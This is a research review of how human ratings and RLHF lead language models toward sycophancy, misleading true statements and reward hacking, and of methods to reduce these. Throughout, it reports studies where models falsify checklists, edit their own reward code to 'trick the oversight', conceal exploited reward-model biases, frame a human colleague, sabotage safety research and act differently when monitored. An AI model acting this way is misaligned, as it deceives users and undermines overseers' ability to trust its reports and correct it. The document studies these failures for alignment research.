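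Two other figures from the paper are weaker evidence than they look. On a wider set of scenarios, GPT-4o-mini had an index of 0.952 and GPT-4o had one of 0.987, which would mean that these widely used assistants are almost completely indifferent to the truth. But these calculations covered only scenarios in which the true information was unfavourable. If the truth hardly varies, an honest model's beliefs and claims should hardly vary either, so there is little correlation to measure. Even a model that admitted nearly every fault could therefore score close to 1.

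### Misleading people with true statements

Liang and colleagues also counted four kinds of misleading language. Empty rhetoric sounds good but has no substance. Weasel words, such as "studies suggest", avoid a firm statement. Paltering is the use of true statements to create a false impression, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. Unverified claims are confident statements made without evidence. The table shows how much more often each appeared after RLHF in the online shop, in BullshitEval (2,400 scenarios covering 100 assistant roles) and in a set of political questions.

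| | Online shop | BullshitEval | Political questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | +39.8% | +9.4% | +6.1% |
| Weasel words | +26.8% | +9.9% | +9.8% |
| Paltering | +57.8% | +7.9% | +4.1% |
| Unverified claims | +55.6% | +9.4% | +4.2% |

A language model judge counted these faults, and whether a reply contains one is partly a matter of opinion. In two studies with 1,500 participants in total, people agreed only slightly more often than chance about which replies contained them. The judge matched the majority 70% to 90% of the time. That is accurate enough to establish the large increases in the shop setting, but the increases of four or five percent on political questions are less certain.

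Paltering seems more deliberate than a careless falsehood because the speaker has to choose which truths to mention. In a statistical model of how well evaluators' purchases turned out, the loss associated with paltering grew from 0.49 to 0.89 after training, while the loss associated with unverified claims stayed about the same.

The judge saw only the text, so it could not observe whether the model intended to mislead. If upbeat replies earn reward, training will favour those that mention a product's strengths and leave out its weaknesses. A model could learn to do this without representing what the customer will believe. It would then mislead the customer without intending to, as the robot hand did when it appeared to grasp an object.

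The trained models had probably learned their habits in conversations like the shop scenarios, since both the models and the scenarios came from the earlier study. The increases were smaller outside the shop, so some of the habits carried over to other roles and to politics, but most of the effect did not.

Models could also mislead people without this training. When Liang and colleagues told assistants to serve both the user and a company with its own interests, all four kinds of misleading language became more common. Unverified claims rose by about 26% in GPT-4o-mini and 27% in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. RLHF in the shop therefore increased a behavior that models were already capable of.

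### Does a sycophantic model know the right answer?

The same question arises when a model abandons a correct answer to agree with a user. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) describes a way to rule out ignorance as the cause. The researchers first asked a model science and maths questions with no other context. They then repeated the questions with a biography in which the user claimed expertise and stated an answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they labelled the result "sycophantic lying". They paired each such case with one that had the same question and biography, but in which the user preferred a different answer and the model kept its original answer.

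This design shows that the model could give a different answer a moment earlier, but calling the switch "lying" assumes that the model still represented the earlier answer as true. It may instead have reasonably reconsidered after reading that a mathematician with a doctorate disagreed, much as Yao and colleagues' base models deferred to a professor.

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) proposes a more direct test that varies who made the false claim and who will see the model's answer. If the false claim shifts the model's answer equally no matter who made it, at least part of the model's agreement is a general response to information in the prompt. If the model agrees less when the user cannot see the answer, part of its agreement depends on the user seeing it. The second result would be much closer to deception, because the model would be giving the user an answer that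 it would not give if the user could not see it.

Evidence from models' internal activity is consistent with models knowingly stating falsehoods, but does not establish that they do. Blank and colleagues cite work that found one direction in a model's internal activity for sycophancy and an independent one for truthfulness. The two would probably overlap if sycophantic agreement worked by changing what the model represents as true, so their independence suggests that a model can shift towards agreement without changing its representation of the truth. This does not show that the model uses that representation to produce its answer, or that it represents the user as being misled.

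### From flattery to tampering with the reward

Some researchers worry that a model that learns to flatter will go on to worse things. Denison and colleagues tested this in 2024 with a series of tasks that a model could only score well on by gaming them. McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024), in *Honesty to Subterfuge*, describe the design and reran it on GPT-4o-mini. The tasks become steadily more serious:

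- The model answers a question on philosophy after the user has stated a view, and agreement earns reward. (Denison and colleagues used politics.)
- A user who is applying to graduate school asks for a rating of some bad poems and will be upset by a low one. A rating of at least 3 out of 5 counts as success.
- A busy user asks whether a checklist is complete. Some items are unfinished, and the model earns reward by reporting that everything is done. There are two versions of this task.
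- The model can see the code that calculates its reward, along with a test meant to block changes. It succeeds by editing the code to give itself a higher score.

Denison and colleagues trained models on every task in a series except the last. For each training task, they sampled many attempts, kept those that gamed the task successfully and fine-tuned the model on them. Models trained this way sometimes went on to edit their own reward, although they had never been rewarded for doing so.

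This is evidence that the exploits spread, but the researchers taught every earlier step on purpose. In the version that McKee-Reid and colleagues reran, honest attempts never entered the training data. The model's instructions also included the location of the reward code and a promise that nobody would see its private reasoning. An ordinary training run might contain a few chances to exploit the reward among many honest tasks. McKee-Reid and colleagues note that Denison's team got similar results in a version that also rewarded helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, which partly answers this objection.

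In the rerun, the original training method did not lead to reward tampering in any of three runs. Two of them stopped after the poetry task because the model produced fewer than ten falsified checklists to train on. McKee-Reid and colleagues then let the model see its score, reflect and try again while generating training data. With this change, the model tampered with its reward in two of three runs, though very rarely. The experiments were small and used one model, so they do not refute the original finding, but they suggest that whether flattery develops into tampering depends heavily on the details of the setup.

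Flattery may not be a necessary step. When McKee-Reid and colleagues let models reflect on low scores without any fine-tuning, GPT-4o-mini falsified the harder of the two checklists in 2% of trials, compared with none of 10,000 single attempts. The rate reached 97% for the most susceptible model they tested. These models had received ordinary safety training, and the experiment did not train them to flatter. They could already find the exploit, and a few rounds of feedback were enough for them to use it.

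The written reasoning in these trials gives some of the clearest signs that a model knew it was making a false claim. In one case, a model honestly reported that the checklist was incomplete. After a low score, it planned to claim the opposite and did. In another, the model wrote that its edit would "trick the oversight into giving me a higher score". But McKee-Reid and colleagues selected these examples, and they caution that the reasoning was often less coherent. Sometimes the model tried to finish the outstanding items, although the prompt stated that it was too late.

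### Exploiting biases that training left out

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) built a model that exploits flaws in reward models and hides that it does so, so that teams of auditors could practise finding the hidden motive. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta et al., 2025) repeated the work with Llama 3.3 70B and published the details.

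The researchers first trained the model on invented documents that described 52 biases of reward models, including accounts of a fictional Oxford study. According to these documents, reward models give higher scores to answers that recommend films, encourage people to vote or add chocolate to recipes. The researchers then used DPO to reward the model for acting on 46 of the biases. They held out five others by removing every training example where any of the five applied.

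After DPO, the model also exploited the five held-out biases more often. It had apparently learned something more general, such as "do what reward models like", rather than just 46 separate habits. Supervised fine-tuning on high-reward answers did not have this effect, which fits Blank and colleagues' finding that comparing good and bad responses can teach more than the good responses alone. The model also had an internal feature that was active both when it exploited a bias and when it read the documents about the biases. This feature also responds to chemistry and other technical text, so it is not specific to reward.

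The documents had described all of the held-out biases, so the model did not discover them by itself. Its willingness to act on what the researchers had told it spread to those biases. A model in ordinary training would first have to work out what its raters or reward model favour. Real models learn a good deal from public text about how developers train them, so the scenario is possible, but the experiment does not show how often it happens.

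The researchers had to train the model separately to hide its behaviour. Before that training, it often revealed the biases when questioned. When a user asked why it had written a probability in two formats, it explained that reward models gave this higher scores and that those scores did not reflect what people actually want. It even mentioned another of the 52 described biases, that reward models give very low scores to any admission that training has flaws. After further DPO on examples of concealment, its admissions fell almost to zero. The experiment therefore shows that a model can exploit biases it was never rewarded for exploiting and still be fairly open about it.

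### From harmless cheating to wider misbehaviour

In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on written conversations in which an assistant games the way its work is scored. Many of the tasks had nothing to do with computers. According to Yudelson and Ivanov's summary in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, the models then gamed unfamiliar tasks, including more realistic ones with more serious exploits. Some of the models, but not all, also misbehaved in ways unrelated to gaming a score.

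Here too, the researchers taught the exploit directly by demonstrating it in every training conversation. The study shows what can happen once a model has learned to game its evaluations, but not whether a model would learn to do this from human ratings, since raters reward answers they like without giving the model examples of an assistant deliberately gaming them.

Experiments with reinforcement learning come closer to that situation, because the model has to produce the exploit itself. Nearly all of them use coding tasks with faulty tests instead of human raters. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that learned to cheat on coding tasks also sabotaged safety research and cooperated with malicious users. Researchers call it "emergent misalignment" when narrow training leads to broader misbehavior like this. MacDiarmid and colleagues had described the cheats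 to the models beforehand, in invented documents or in the prompt, so the models did not have to discover them.

Working at the UK AI Security Institute, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) tried to reproduce the result with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. Their models learned to cheat reliably, but other misbehaviour was inconsistent. Average misalignment across the tests was 4.0% to 6.4% in the most misaligned runs where a prompt described the cheats, and 5.7% to 12.8% in runs where training documents described them.

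One test accounts for much of this. In the test, a trading assistant can invent a compliance violation by a human colleague, which would lead the firm to give the AI a larger role. In the runs that used documents, the OLMo models did so between 15% and 65% of the time. On general questions that had revealed emergent misalignment in earlier work, the models from those runs gave misaligned answers only 2.1% to 3.5% of the time. Framing a colleague is deception, but a model that does this in one scenario and behaves normally in most others has not acquired a consistent aim to deceive.

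Yudelson and Ivanov found that cheating spread even less to other misbehaviour. They trained two open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B, on a varied set of coding tasks that the models could cheat on, without telling them how. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before cheating, and learned to replace a basic system program with a dummy that always reported success. After training, both models cheated more on unfamiliar tasks, including a chess match against a strong program. But their scores on the tests of sabotage, cooperation with malicious users and similar behaviour stayed near zero, except on one test that Kimi had also sometimes failed before training.

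Fine-tuning on written examples of insecure code did produce emergent misalignment in the models, so they were not immune to it. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that their reinforcement learning taught a collection of tricks instead of a general disposition. The models often tried one obvious exploit and stopped if it failed, whereas a model determined to maximise its score would presumably have kept trying. The researchers also acknowledge that longer or better-tuned training might have had a stronger effect.

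### Fine-tuning on sycophancy changed little else

None of these coding exploits depends on a rater wanting to hear something pleasant. Baek, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, test more directly whether flattery spreads. They fine-tuned four open models, with 20 to 235 billion parameters, on sycophantic answers. The original dataset contained only the answers, so they had GPT-5-mini write full responses.

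They then tested the models on open-ended questions (such as what they would do with great power), willingness to lie about facts, harmful requests, and common misconceptions. GPT-4o judged the open-ended and factual answers. Fine-tuning on sycophancy raised the measures of misalignment by less than five percentage points over the base models.

After fine-tuning, three of the four models were significantly better at telling text in a researcher's style from text in an ordinary user's style, which Baek and colleagues treat as a sign that a model is aware of being tested. The small change in misalignment is therefore unlikely to mean that the fine-tuning had no effect.

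Still, this result doesn't rule out that sycophancy spreads. A four-point increase would matter if it raised a model's rate of a serious kind of lie from 1% to 5%. The fine-tuning also trained the model to imitate finished answers, and Sheshadri and colleagues found that DPO produced more generalisation than imitation did. The tests measured broad misalignment, not related exploits such as inventing evidence or using facts selectively, which a sycophantic model might well acquire first.

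Training on other kinds of bad answers has had larger effects. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) fine-tuned models on severely wrong medical advice and found an overall deception rate of 34.5% on a dishonesty test, compared with 22.2% after training on ordinary medical data. Models trained on subtly insecure code scored 43.2% on strategic deception, compared with 23.7% for normal code. These figures are not directly comparable with those of Baek and colleagues, who used different tests and models, but they show that narrow fine-tuning can make a model less honest in other areas.

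Sycophancy and reward hacking also respond differently to the same training. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) found that several methods for making a model's behaviour more consistent reliably reduced reward hacking and increased sycophancy. The paper suggests that agreeing with the user works almost everywhere, whereas a trick for passing one test works only on that test. If both behaviours came from a single tendency to game evaluations, they would probably rise and fall together.

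### Does it matter whether the model takes the behaviour to be wrong?

A popular explanation for these differences is that a model learns what sort of character it is from the behaviour that training rewards. A model trained to write insecure code for unsuspecting users becomes malicious in other ways because a malicious person would write such code. Training a model to agree with people about philosophy teaches it little about its character, since a polite person would do the same. On this account, an exploit spreads to other behaviour to the extent that the model associates it with wrongdoing.

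The contrast between insecure code and sycophancy fits this explanation. An experiment in *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) fits it only in part. Telling a model during training that cheating was acceptable prevented wider misbehaviour, but teaching it the same view beforehand through documents did not.

Yudelson and Ivanov tested the reverse by telling models, partway through training, that cheating was terrible and evil and that they must never do it. If the explanation were complete, a model that cheated anyway should have learned that it was a bad character. Cheating fell briefly and then recovered, but scores on the tests of wider misalignment barely moved. The models never mentioned the instruction in their reasoning, so they may have learned to ignore it. An ignored instruction may not change how a model regards its cheating, so the test is weaker than it first appears.

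GPT-OSS's behaviour is stronger evidence against this explanation. The model wrote "let's cheat" and labelled its own behaviour as cheating throughout training, yet it did not become broadly misaligned. Golechha and colleagues' results also fit the explanation poorly. When the prompt described the cheats and told the model not to use them, the smaller OLMo model was less misaligned than when it had learned about the cheats from documents and had no such instruction.

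The words a model uses about its behaviour may be a poor guide to the associations that matter. "Cheat" in a coding task might be closer to a programmer's shortcut than to fraud. The explanation could then still hold, but it would be hard to test, because researchers would have to measure the association inside the model before training and use it to predict how far the behaviour spreads. For now, the explanation helps account for some results after the fact. The training method, the model and the variety of tasks also seem to matter, and no experiment here separates all of their effects.

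### How much deception the evidence supports

There is good evidence of indifference to truth in one setting. Training for immediate satisfaction made two small models claim desirable features largely regardless of the facts, and their claims became less closely tied to their measured beliefs. The effect was much smaller on other subjects. It is not known whether this indifference is common in current assistants, because their developers also reward accuracy, and the published figures for commercial models come from a test that could not identify indifference well.

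There is weaker but real evidence that models knowingly make false statements. The trained shopping assistants often contradicted information in their own prompts, and they asserted many statements that they assigned a low probability. Some models in the checklist experiments wrote out a plan to give a false report and then followed it. These cases meet part of the definition of deception, since the model says something it represents as false and earns reward for doing so. But there is usually no evidence that the false belief this produces in someone else plays any part in the model's choice. Wen and colleagues' experiment on convincing wrong answers leaves the same gap, because it measured what evaluators believed and not what the model believed.

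There is little evidence that exploiting raters produces a general aim to deceive. The strongest examples of exploits leading to wider misbehaviour, including the serious cases in models at Anthropic, came after researchers deliberately rewarded gaming, demonstrated it or described the available exploits to the model. Yudelson and Ivanov's models, which had to find the exploits themselves, showed almost no wider misalignment. Sycophancy, the exploit most closely tied to human ratings, changed broad measures of misalignment only slightly.

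Even behaviour that suggests a hidden aim may have another cause. Some models behave better when they believe they are being monitored, which many researchers interpret as an attempt by the models to protect their goals. Baek and colleagues propose that the models may instead be acting out what they think AI researchers expect to see. The team found that internal features related to ratings were more active in monitored conversations, while features related to being caught hardly changed. The difference was about the size of its margin of error, and the team does not rule out that the models are protecting their goals. If the proposal is right, though, some apparent scheming is a form of sycophancy towards researchers.

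## Which changes to ratings, rewards and training reduce exploitation?

Raters' mistakes shape a model only if they enter the ratings, are reproduced in the reward, and training then optimises for that reward. Developers can intervene at each step by helping raters judge better, correcting the reward model or changing what training maximises. In some tasks they can also replace ratings with grades from an answer key or a program. Most studies measure a method's effect only at the step it changes, so there is often no evidence that the finished model misleads people less. Blank and colleagues tried the simplest option, deleting suspect examples from the preference data, but it barely reduced capitulation.

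### Showing raters evidence instead of verdicts

Researchers have long proposed using models to help raters find mistakes. One approach is a critic model, which points out flaws in a response. Another is debate, in which two models argue opposite sides before a human judge. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) describes this early work's results as promising but mixed. CriticGPT, a critic model that OpenAI introduced in 2024, outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. Debate helped only when the debaters had information that the judge lacked.

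Jain and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tested which kinds of assistance help raters. Raters judged whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini were factually accurate. An AI checker did the same task by searching the web, selecting quotations, reasoning about them and giving a verdict. The researchers ran the checker 50 times per sentence and measured its confidence as the share of valid runs that agreed with the majority verdict. The checker was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual raters and 80.6% for a majority vote among them.

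The raters were still useful on the 280 sentences where the checker's confidence was 62% or less. The checker was right on 60.5% of these, and the raters' majority vote was right on 71.3%. Using the majority vote for these sentences and the checker's verdict for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The researchers then varied how much of the checker's work the raters could see. Raters who saw its verdict, explanation and confidence relied on the checker too much. Those who saw only its search results and quotations did better when the checker was right and no worse when it was wrong. Showing only this evidence raised combined accuracy to 91.3%, which implies that these raters were right about 85% of the time on the difficult sentences.

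The gain may be slightly inflated, because the researchers chose the 62% threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the gain. As raters improved with practice, the evidence stopped helping them, and help that included a verdict made them worse.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, found that help from a model can hide the model's own errors. The study collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on 3,957 questions about facts, reasoning, bias, deception and unsafe actions by AI agents. Some raters worked alone. Others saw three candidate answers from Claude Sonnet, each with a short rationale. A third group worked through the question in steps, many of which Gemini had already filled in. The table compares majority votes of three raters with and without help.

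| Kind of help | Accuracy on all questions | Accuracy where the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Three candidate answers | 62.5% to 61.7% | 36.7% to 20.6% |
| Question split into steps | 62.5% to 64.5% | 36.2% to 21.8% |

The last column matters most for training because a policy can exploit whatever errors raters let through, and a policy that resembles the assistant will probably make many of the same errors. Raters corrected Sonnet on 12.7% of all questions without help, but on about 7% when they saw its candidate answers. Their accuracy at recognising unsafe plans also fell, from 89.7% to 81.2% with candidate answers and 84.9% with steps.

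Offering raters alternatives did not prevent this. When Sonnet's preferred candidate was wrong but another was right, raters who picked a candidate chose the right one only 11% of the time on a test about lying and 16% on a test about values. They saw the candidates in random order and did not know which one Sonnet preferred, so they were not deferring to its ranking. The wrong answer may have had a better rationale, or raters may have preferred it for the same reasons Sonnet did.

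Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons are observational, so differences between the groups of raters may explain part of the drop. Their results also varied widely between tasks. Both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points on questions about bias and fairness, but candidate answers lowered it by 26 points on one set of factual questions. The assistant could not search the web for those factual questions, whereas Jain and colleagues' raters benefited from seeing search results.

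Choosing between human and AI answers worked less well than in the earlier study. Picking the correct answer whenever either Sonnet or the unaided rater had it would have given 78.0% accuracy, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet alone. But across 260 combinations of data, confidence measures and answer sources, accuracy with the best selection rule for each averaged 0.3 points below that of the better single source. Neither study involved training a model on the improved ratings, so they show how to reduce rater error but not how much this would reduce a model's exploitation of it.

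Developers could also have someone other than the prompt's writer rate the responses. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this would make reward models less sycophantic, because the writer is likely to share any mistaken belief in the prompt. They have not tested the idea.

### Rating advice after seeing its consequences

The shop assistants that learned to claim missing features came from an experiment with a remedy. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, proposed collecting ratings after the customer has seen the result of a purchase, using a simulation in place of a real one:

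1. A simulated customer talks to the assistant and decides what to buy, if anything.
2. A second model, the simulator, reveals what happens next, such as whether the television has the 8K screen the customer needed.
3. The customer compares two such episodes and picks the better one.
4. PPO or DPO trains the assistant on these choices.

A customer who rates the assistant at the end of the conversation is rating a prediction, so the assistant can raise its rating by making the prediction more optimistic. Once the customer knows the outcome, exaggeration no longer helps. Liang and colleagues argue that this holds even if the outcome is simulated and the simulator makes mistakes, as long as the mistakes don't depend on what the assistant said. A simulator with a consistent error would still teach the assistant something false, but training wouldn't reward the assistant for causing the error.

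A study with 200 people tested the method in ten shopping scenarios. Half used a version of Llama-3-8B trained on immediate ratings, and half used one trained on ratings given after the outcome. The true utility of a decision was −1 for a product that lacked the required feature, 0 for buying nothing and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product. The regret rate was based on whether buyers wanted to return the item.

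| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Participants' rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Participants' rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

This evidence is unusually complete because it traces the effect of a change in the ratings through to real people's decisions. In the first row, participants were about equally satisfied with the two assistants until they learned what they had bought, so a live test based on immediate ratings would have missed the difference between the assistants.

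Shopping suits the method because the simulator can look up whether a product has the feature. If someone asks whether to leave a partner, a simulator would have to invent the consequences, and it might share the raters' blind spots about them. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that decisions with long chains of consequences would need more elaborate simulations. The training labels came from a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, playing the customer, and participants in the human study received prepared answers to a few set questions.

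The benefit of training the assistant to be truthful about products extended only partly beyond shopping. Its average score on a hallucination test improved from 0.44 for the original model to 0.50, compared with 0.43 after training on immediate ratings. The training did little to stop the assistant agreeing with users, as its sycophancy score fell only from 0.685 to 0.667 (lower is better).

### Removing a bias from the reward model

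A developer who can't improve the ratings may still be able to correct the reward model that learned from them. Fein and colleagues do this without retraining it. They start with pairs of answers that differ only in the unwanted feature, such as a concise and a wordy version of the same correct solution. For each answer, they record h, the list of numbers that the reward model computes just before it produces a score. They subtract the average h of the concise answers from that of the wordy ones and scale the result to length 1, which gives a direction p. For each new response, they then calculate

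h_new = h − α × (p · h) × p

Here p · h measures how strongly the response shows the feature, and α sets how much of it to remove. At α = 1, nothing is left along the direction p, and the reward model scores the rest.

Suppose h has only two numbers, the first for correctness and the second for length, and the reward is the first plus half the second. A long wrong answer with h = (0, 3) gets a reward of 1.5, while a short correct one with h = (1, 0) gets 1. Removing the length direction, (0, 1), lowers the wrong answer's reward to 0 and leaves the correct answer's reward at 1.

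The method worked well for length in real reward models. It reduced the correlation between DeBERTa's scores and length from 0.61 to 0.07 on a benchmark the team had not used to find the direction. In best-of-64 selection on general prompts, the average correlation across the five reward models fell from 0.10 to 0.04. The chosen answers also won more length-controlled comparisons for four of the five models.

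The correction worked even better for hedging. Afterward, every reward model scored the direct version of an answer higher when it had ranked the plain answers correctly, and the hedged version higher when it had not. This suggests that the reward models contained some information about their own reliability, which a general penalty on hedging had hidden.

Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only slightly with the length correction, from 70.1% to 69.3%, and did not change with the hedging correction. The team came closest to testing the effect on a model's answers with best-of-64 sampling.

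The same method failed for sycophancy. The reward models favored a user's wrong answer 24% to 63% of the time on questions they could otherwise answer. Fein and colleagues could not reduce this without making the models less likely to agree with users who were right, or causing other problems.

To see why, suppose the second number in the example stands for agreement with the user instead of length, and the measured direction is (0.6, 0.8) because the reward model represents agreement and correctness partly with the same activity. When the user is right, a correct answer has h = (1, 1) and gets a reward of 1.5, while a wrong answer that disagrees has h = (0, 0) and gets 0. Removing the direction cuts the correct answer's reward to 0.1, so it loses almost all of its lead.

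Length and hedging are fairly easy to isolate because they can vary while the content stays the same. But the value of agreement depends on whether the user is right, which a correction that treats all agreement alike ignores.

### Fixing individual neurons instead

Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, correct several formatting biases at once. They look for neurons whose activity rises or falls with one of five features: length, number of paragraphs, overlap with the words of the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. When the reward model scores a response, they hold those neurons at their median activity to estimate what the score would be if all responses had the same formatting. The method alters fewer than 2% of the neurons.

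It avoids the harm that cruder corrections cause, partly because it changes little. The table compares it with a simple length penalty of 0.001 points per character, using the reward model FsfairX. RM-Bench's comparisons are easy when the better answer has the more elaborate style and hard when the worse answer does. The last three rows describe versions of Llama-3-8B that the researchers trained with DPO on labels from each reward model. GPT-4 judged their answers.

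| | No correction | Length penalty | Fixed neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model accuracy, easy comparisons | 88.4% | 82.4% | 89.0% |
| Reward model accuracy, hard comparisons | 49.8% | 59.6% | 49.0% |
| Trained model's win rate | 49.7% | 46.9% | 51.2% |
| Trained model's win rate, adjusted for length | 37.8% | 44.0% | 39.5% |
| Trained model's average answer length | 2,368 | 1,881 | 2,345 |

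The length penalty reduced the bias much more than fixing the neurons did, and the trained model's answers became about a fifth shorter. Fixing the neurons barely changed answer length and slightly improved both win rates. Which result is better depends on whether the extra length was useful, and that can't be determined using a judge that favours long answers. Shinoda and colleagues tested trained policies, which Fein and colleagues did not, but the Shinoda method covers only formatting, not hedging or sycophancy.

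### Penalising agreement with false beliefs

Shapira and colleagues leave the ratings and the reward model alone and add a penalty during optimisation. They look for the policy that stays as close as possible to the result of ordinary RLHF, as measured by KL divergence, without agreeing with false beliefs more often than the base model does. They prove that there is exactly one such policy. Training can reach it by subtracting a fixed amount λ from the reward of every response that agrees with a false belief:

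λ = max(0, (1/β) × ln(m₁/m₀))

As before, m₁ and m₀ are the average weights exp(βr) of agreeing and correcting responses. The penalty doesn't change the reward ranking among corrections or among agreeing responses, so training can still improve the clarity or tone of both kinds.

In the example where the base model agrees 30% of the time and raters prefer agreement 60 to 40, m₁/m₀ equals 1.5^β. The penalty is therefore ln 1.5, or 0.41, at every β. It cancels the reward gap exactly, so agreement stays at 30%. Without the penalty, agreement would rise to 76% at β = 5.

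Agreement does not fall below 30%, however, because the penalty only stops it from increasing. This is a serious limit if most sycophancy is already present when preference training begins, as it was in the three open models that Yang and colleagues followed. A developer could double the penalty to 0.81, which would bring agreement down to 5% at β = 5. But that goes beyond the minimal change Shapira and colleagues analysed, and any mistakes in identifying agreement would matter more.

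The right penalty can also depend on how hard the developer optimises. In the earlier case where a few sycophantic answers are very appealing, agreement falls at β = 1, so no penalty is needed. At β = 3 agreement rises to 64%, and preventing the rise takes a penalty of 0.47. A developer who set the penalty after testing only at β = 1 would leave it at zero.

Unlike removing an agreement direction from the reward model, this method applies only where the user is wrong, so it does not penalise a model for agreeing with a user who is right. But the developer has to know which training prompts contain false beliefs and needs a detector that recognises agreement. A response can support a belief through what it leaves out, and a detector that misses this would give the policy a new exploit. Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would also take too much computation, so Shapira and colleagues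 suggest a single penalty that prevents agreement with false beliefs from growing on average.

They did not train a model with their penalty. They cite 2024 work by Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy in best-of-N selection by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward. That result supports the general approach but does not show that the smallest sufficient penalty preserves more of RLHF's benefits than a cruder one.

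### Separate rewards for resisting pressure and following evidence

A model that never changes its answer would resist all pressure, but it would also ignore good evidence. Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, therefore reward resisting pressure and responding to evidence separately. A doctor's explanation of how a drug works would count as evidence, whereas telling the model to agree because the user is a doctor is pressure. For each question, they write one passage of evidence supporting the user's opinion and another opposing it. They record the model's answer to each passage without pressure, then repeat the question with the user claiming one of three levels of authority.

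A second model estimates whether one text supports, contradicts or is neutral towards another, and these estimates supply most of the reward:

- Pressure resistance: one minus the probability that the answer contradicts the model's own unpressured answer to the same evidence.
- Use of evidence: the probability that the unpressured answer supports the new one.
- Change of position: when the evidence opposes the user, the probability that the unpressured answer supports the new one, minus the probability that it contradicts it.
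- Agreement: a deduction for evasive language and for supporting the user's opinion.
- Factual correctness, for maths and physics only.

The reward for factual correctness uses the same formula as the reward for use of evidence, so in practice it gives use of evidence more weight and doesn't separately check whether the answer is true. If the model's answer without pressure is wrong, training can reward the model for keeping that answer under pressure.

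Training begins with supervised fine-tuning on the unpressured answers and continues with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that score above their average. The training data contain 800 groups of prompts and no human ratings.

Mohsin and colleagues then tested the models on SycophancyEval, which applies forms of pressure that were absent from their training data. When the user suggested a wrong answer, sycophancy fell by 16 to 17 percentage points in all five models, for example from 71.5% to 55.0% in Llama-3.1-8B. The trained models still followed more than half of the wrong suggestions. The rate of giving in to "Are you sure?" was already low and fell by up to four points.

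On ELEPHANT, a test that uses requests for personal advice, models validated the user's feelings less often and avoided direct guidance less often, with these measures improving by 11 to 18 points. Models were no more likely to challenge a questionable premise or the user's moral position. Doing so requires a model to notice a problem that nobody has pointed out, which learning to resist claims of authority does not teach.

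Some of the paper's other results are less reliable. It reports negative values for a measure defined as an average probability, and identical scores for one model on factual and opinion questions. The text also contradicts a table on whether supervised fine-tuning alone helps with pressure. The SycophancyEval results are the best reason to take the method seriously because they do not depend on these measures.

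### Credit for admitting uncertainty

If a correct answer earns one point and everything else earns nothing, guessing always has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. A model with a 20% chance of being right expects 0.2 points from a guess. A developer can change this by deducting points for wrong answers. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). Answering then has the higher expected score only if the chance of being right is greater than t. With t = 0.75, for example, a wrong answer loses three points.

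The same idea works for stated confidence. If a model states confidence c, the grader can subtract (c − 1)² when the answer is right and c² when it is wrong. For a model that is right with probability p, the average loss is

(c − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second term doesn't depend on c, so the model loses least when it states its true chance of being right.

The model in the earlier example is right 90% of the time on half its answers and 50% of the time on the rest. Its average loss is 0.17 if it states 90% and 50% confidence, 0.21 if it claims 70% throughout (its overall accuracy), and 0.30 if it always claims certainty. This grading therefore rewards a model for showing which of its answers a user should check.

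Both schemes remove the incentive to bluff, but they require knowing whether the answer was right, so they can't be used where the original problem is that raters can't check answers. They also grade only an explicit refusal or a stated confidence number, so a model can attach a modest number to an answer that otherwise sounds completely certain.

Correcting a reward model's preference for confident claims is a weaker substitute, but it needs no answer key during training. Fein and colleagues removed the directions associated with low, medium and high confidence labels. In Skywork-Qwen-8B, the correlation between the confidence label the reward model preferred and whether it got the question right rose from 0.18 to 0.39. In Skywork-Llama-8B, it fell from 0.35 to 0.13, apparently because the correction removed useful confidence information along with the bias. Removing the directions at half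 strength left that model's correlation almost unchanged, so developers would have to tune the correction for each reward model.

### Grades that a program can check

When a program can test the answer, developers can avoid ratings, but the tests have to be thorough. In Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, the false positive rate rose much less when training required code to pass every test instead of only the two easiest. Shapira and colleagues point out that a reward meant to track correctness is badly specified if it still favours agreement.

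This is some of the best evidence for any method because it includes human evaluators. However, someone has to write the tests, and only some tasks allow them. Checkable rewards also don't directly address opinions or advice, and OLMo 3 became more agreeable on opinion questions during that stage of its training.

### AI agents that search for fixes

Choosing and tuning these methods takes a lot of time, so some researchers have started to hand the work to AI agents. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) reported that an automated agent had reduced sycophancy and other safety failures through fine-tuning. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents a harder test with ten kinds of failure, including sycophancy, deception and hiding uncertainty.

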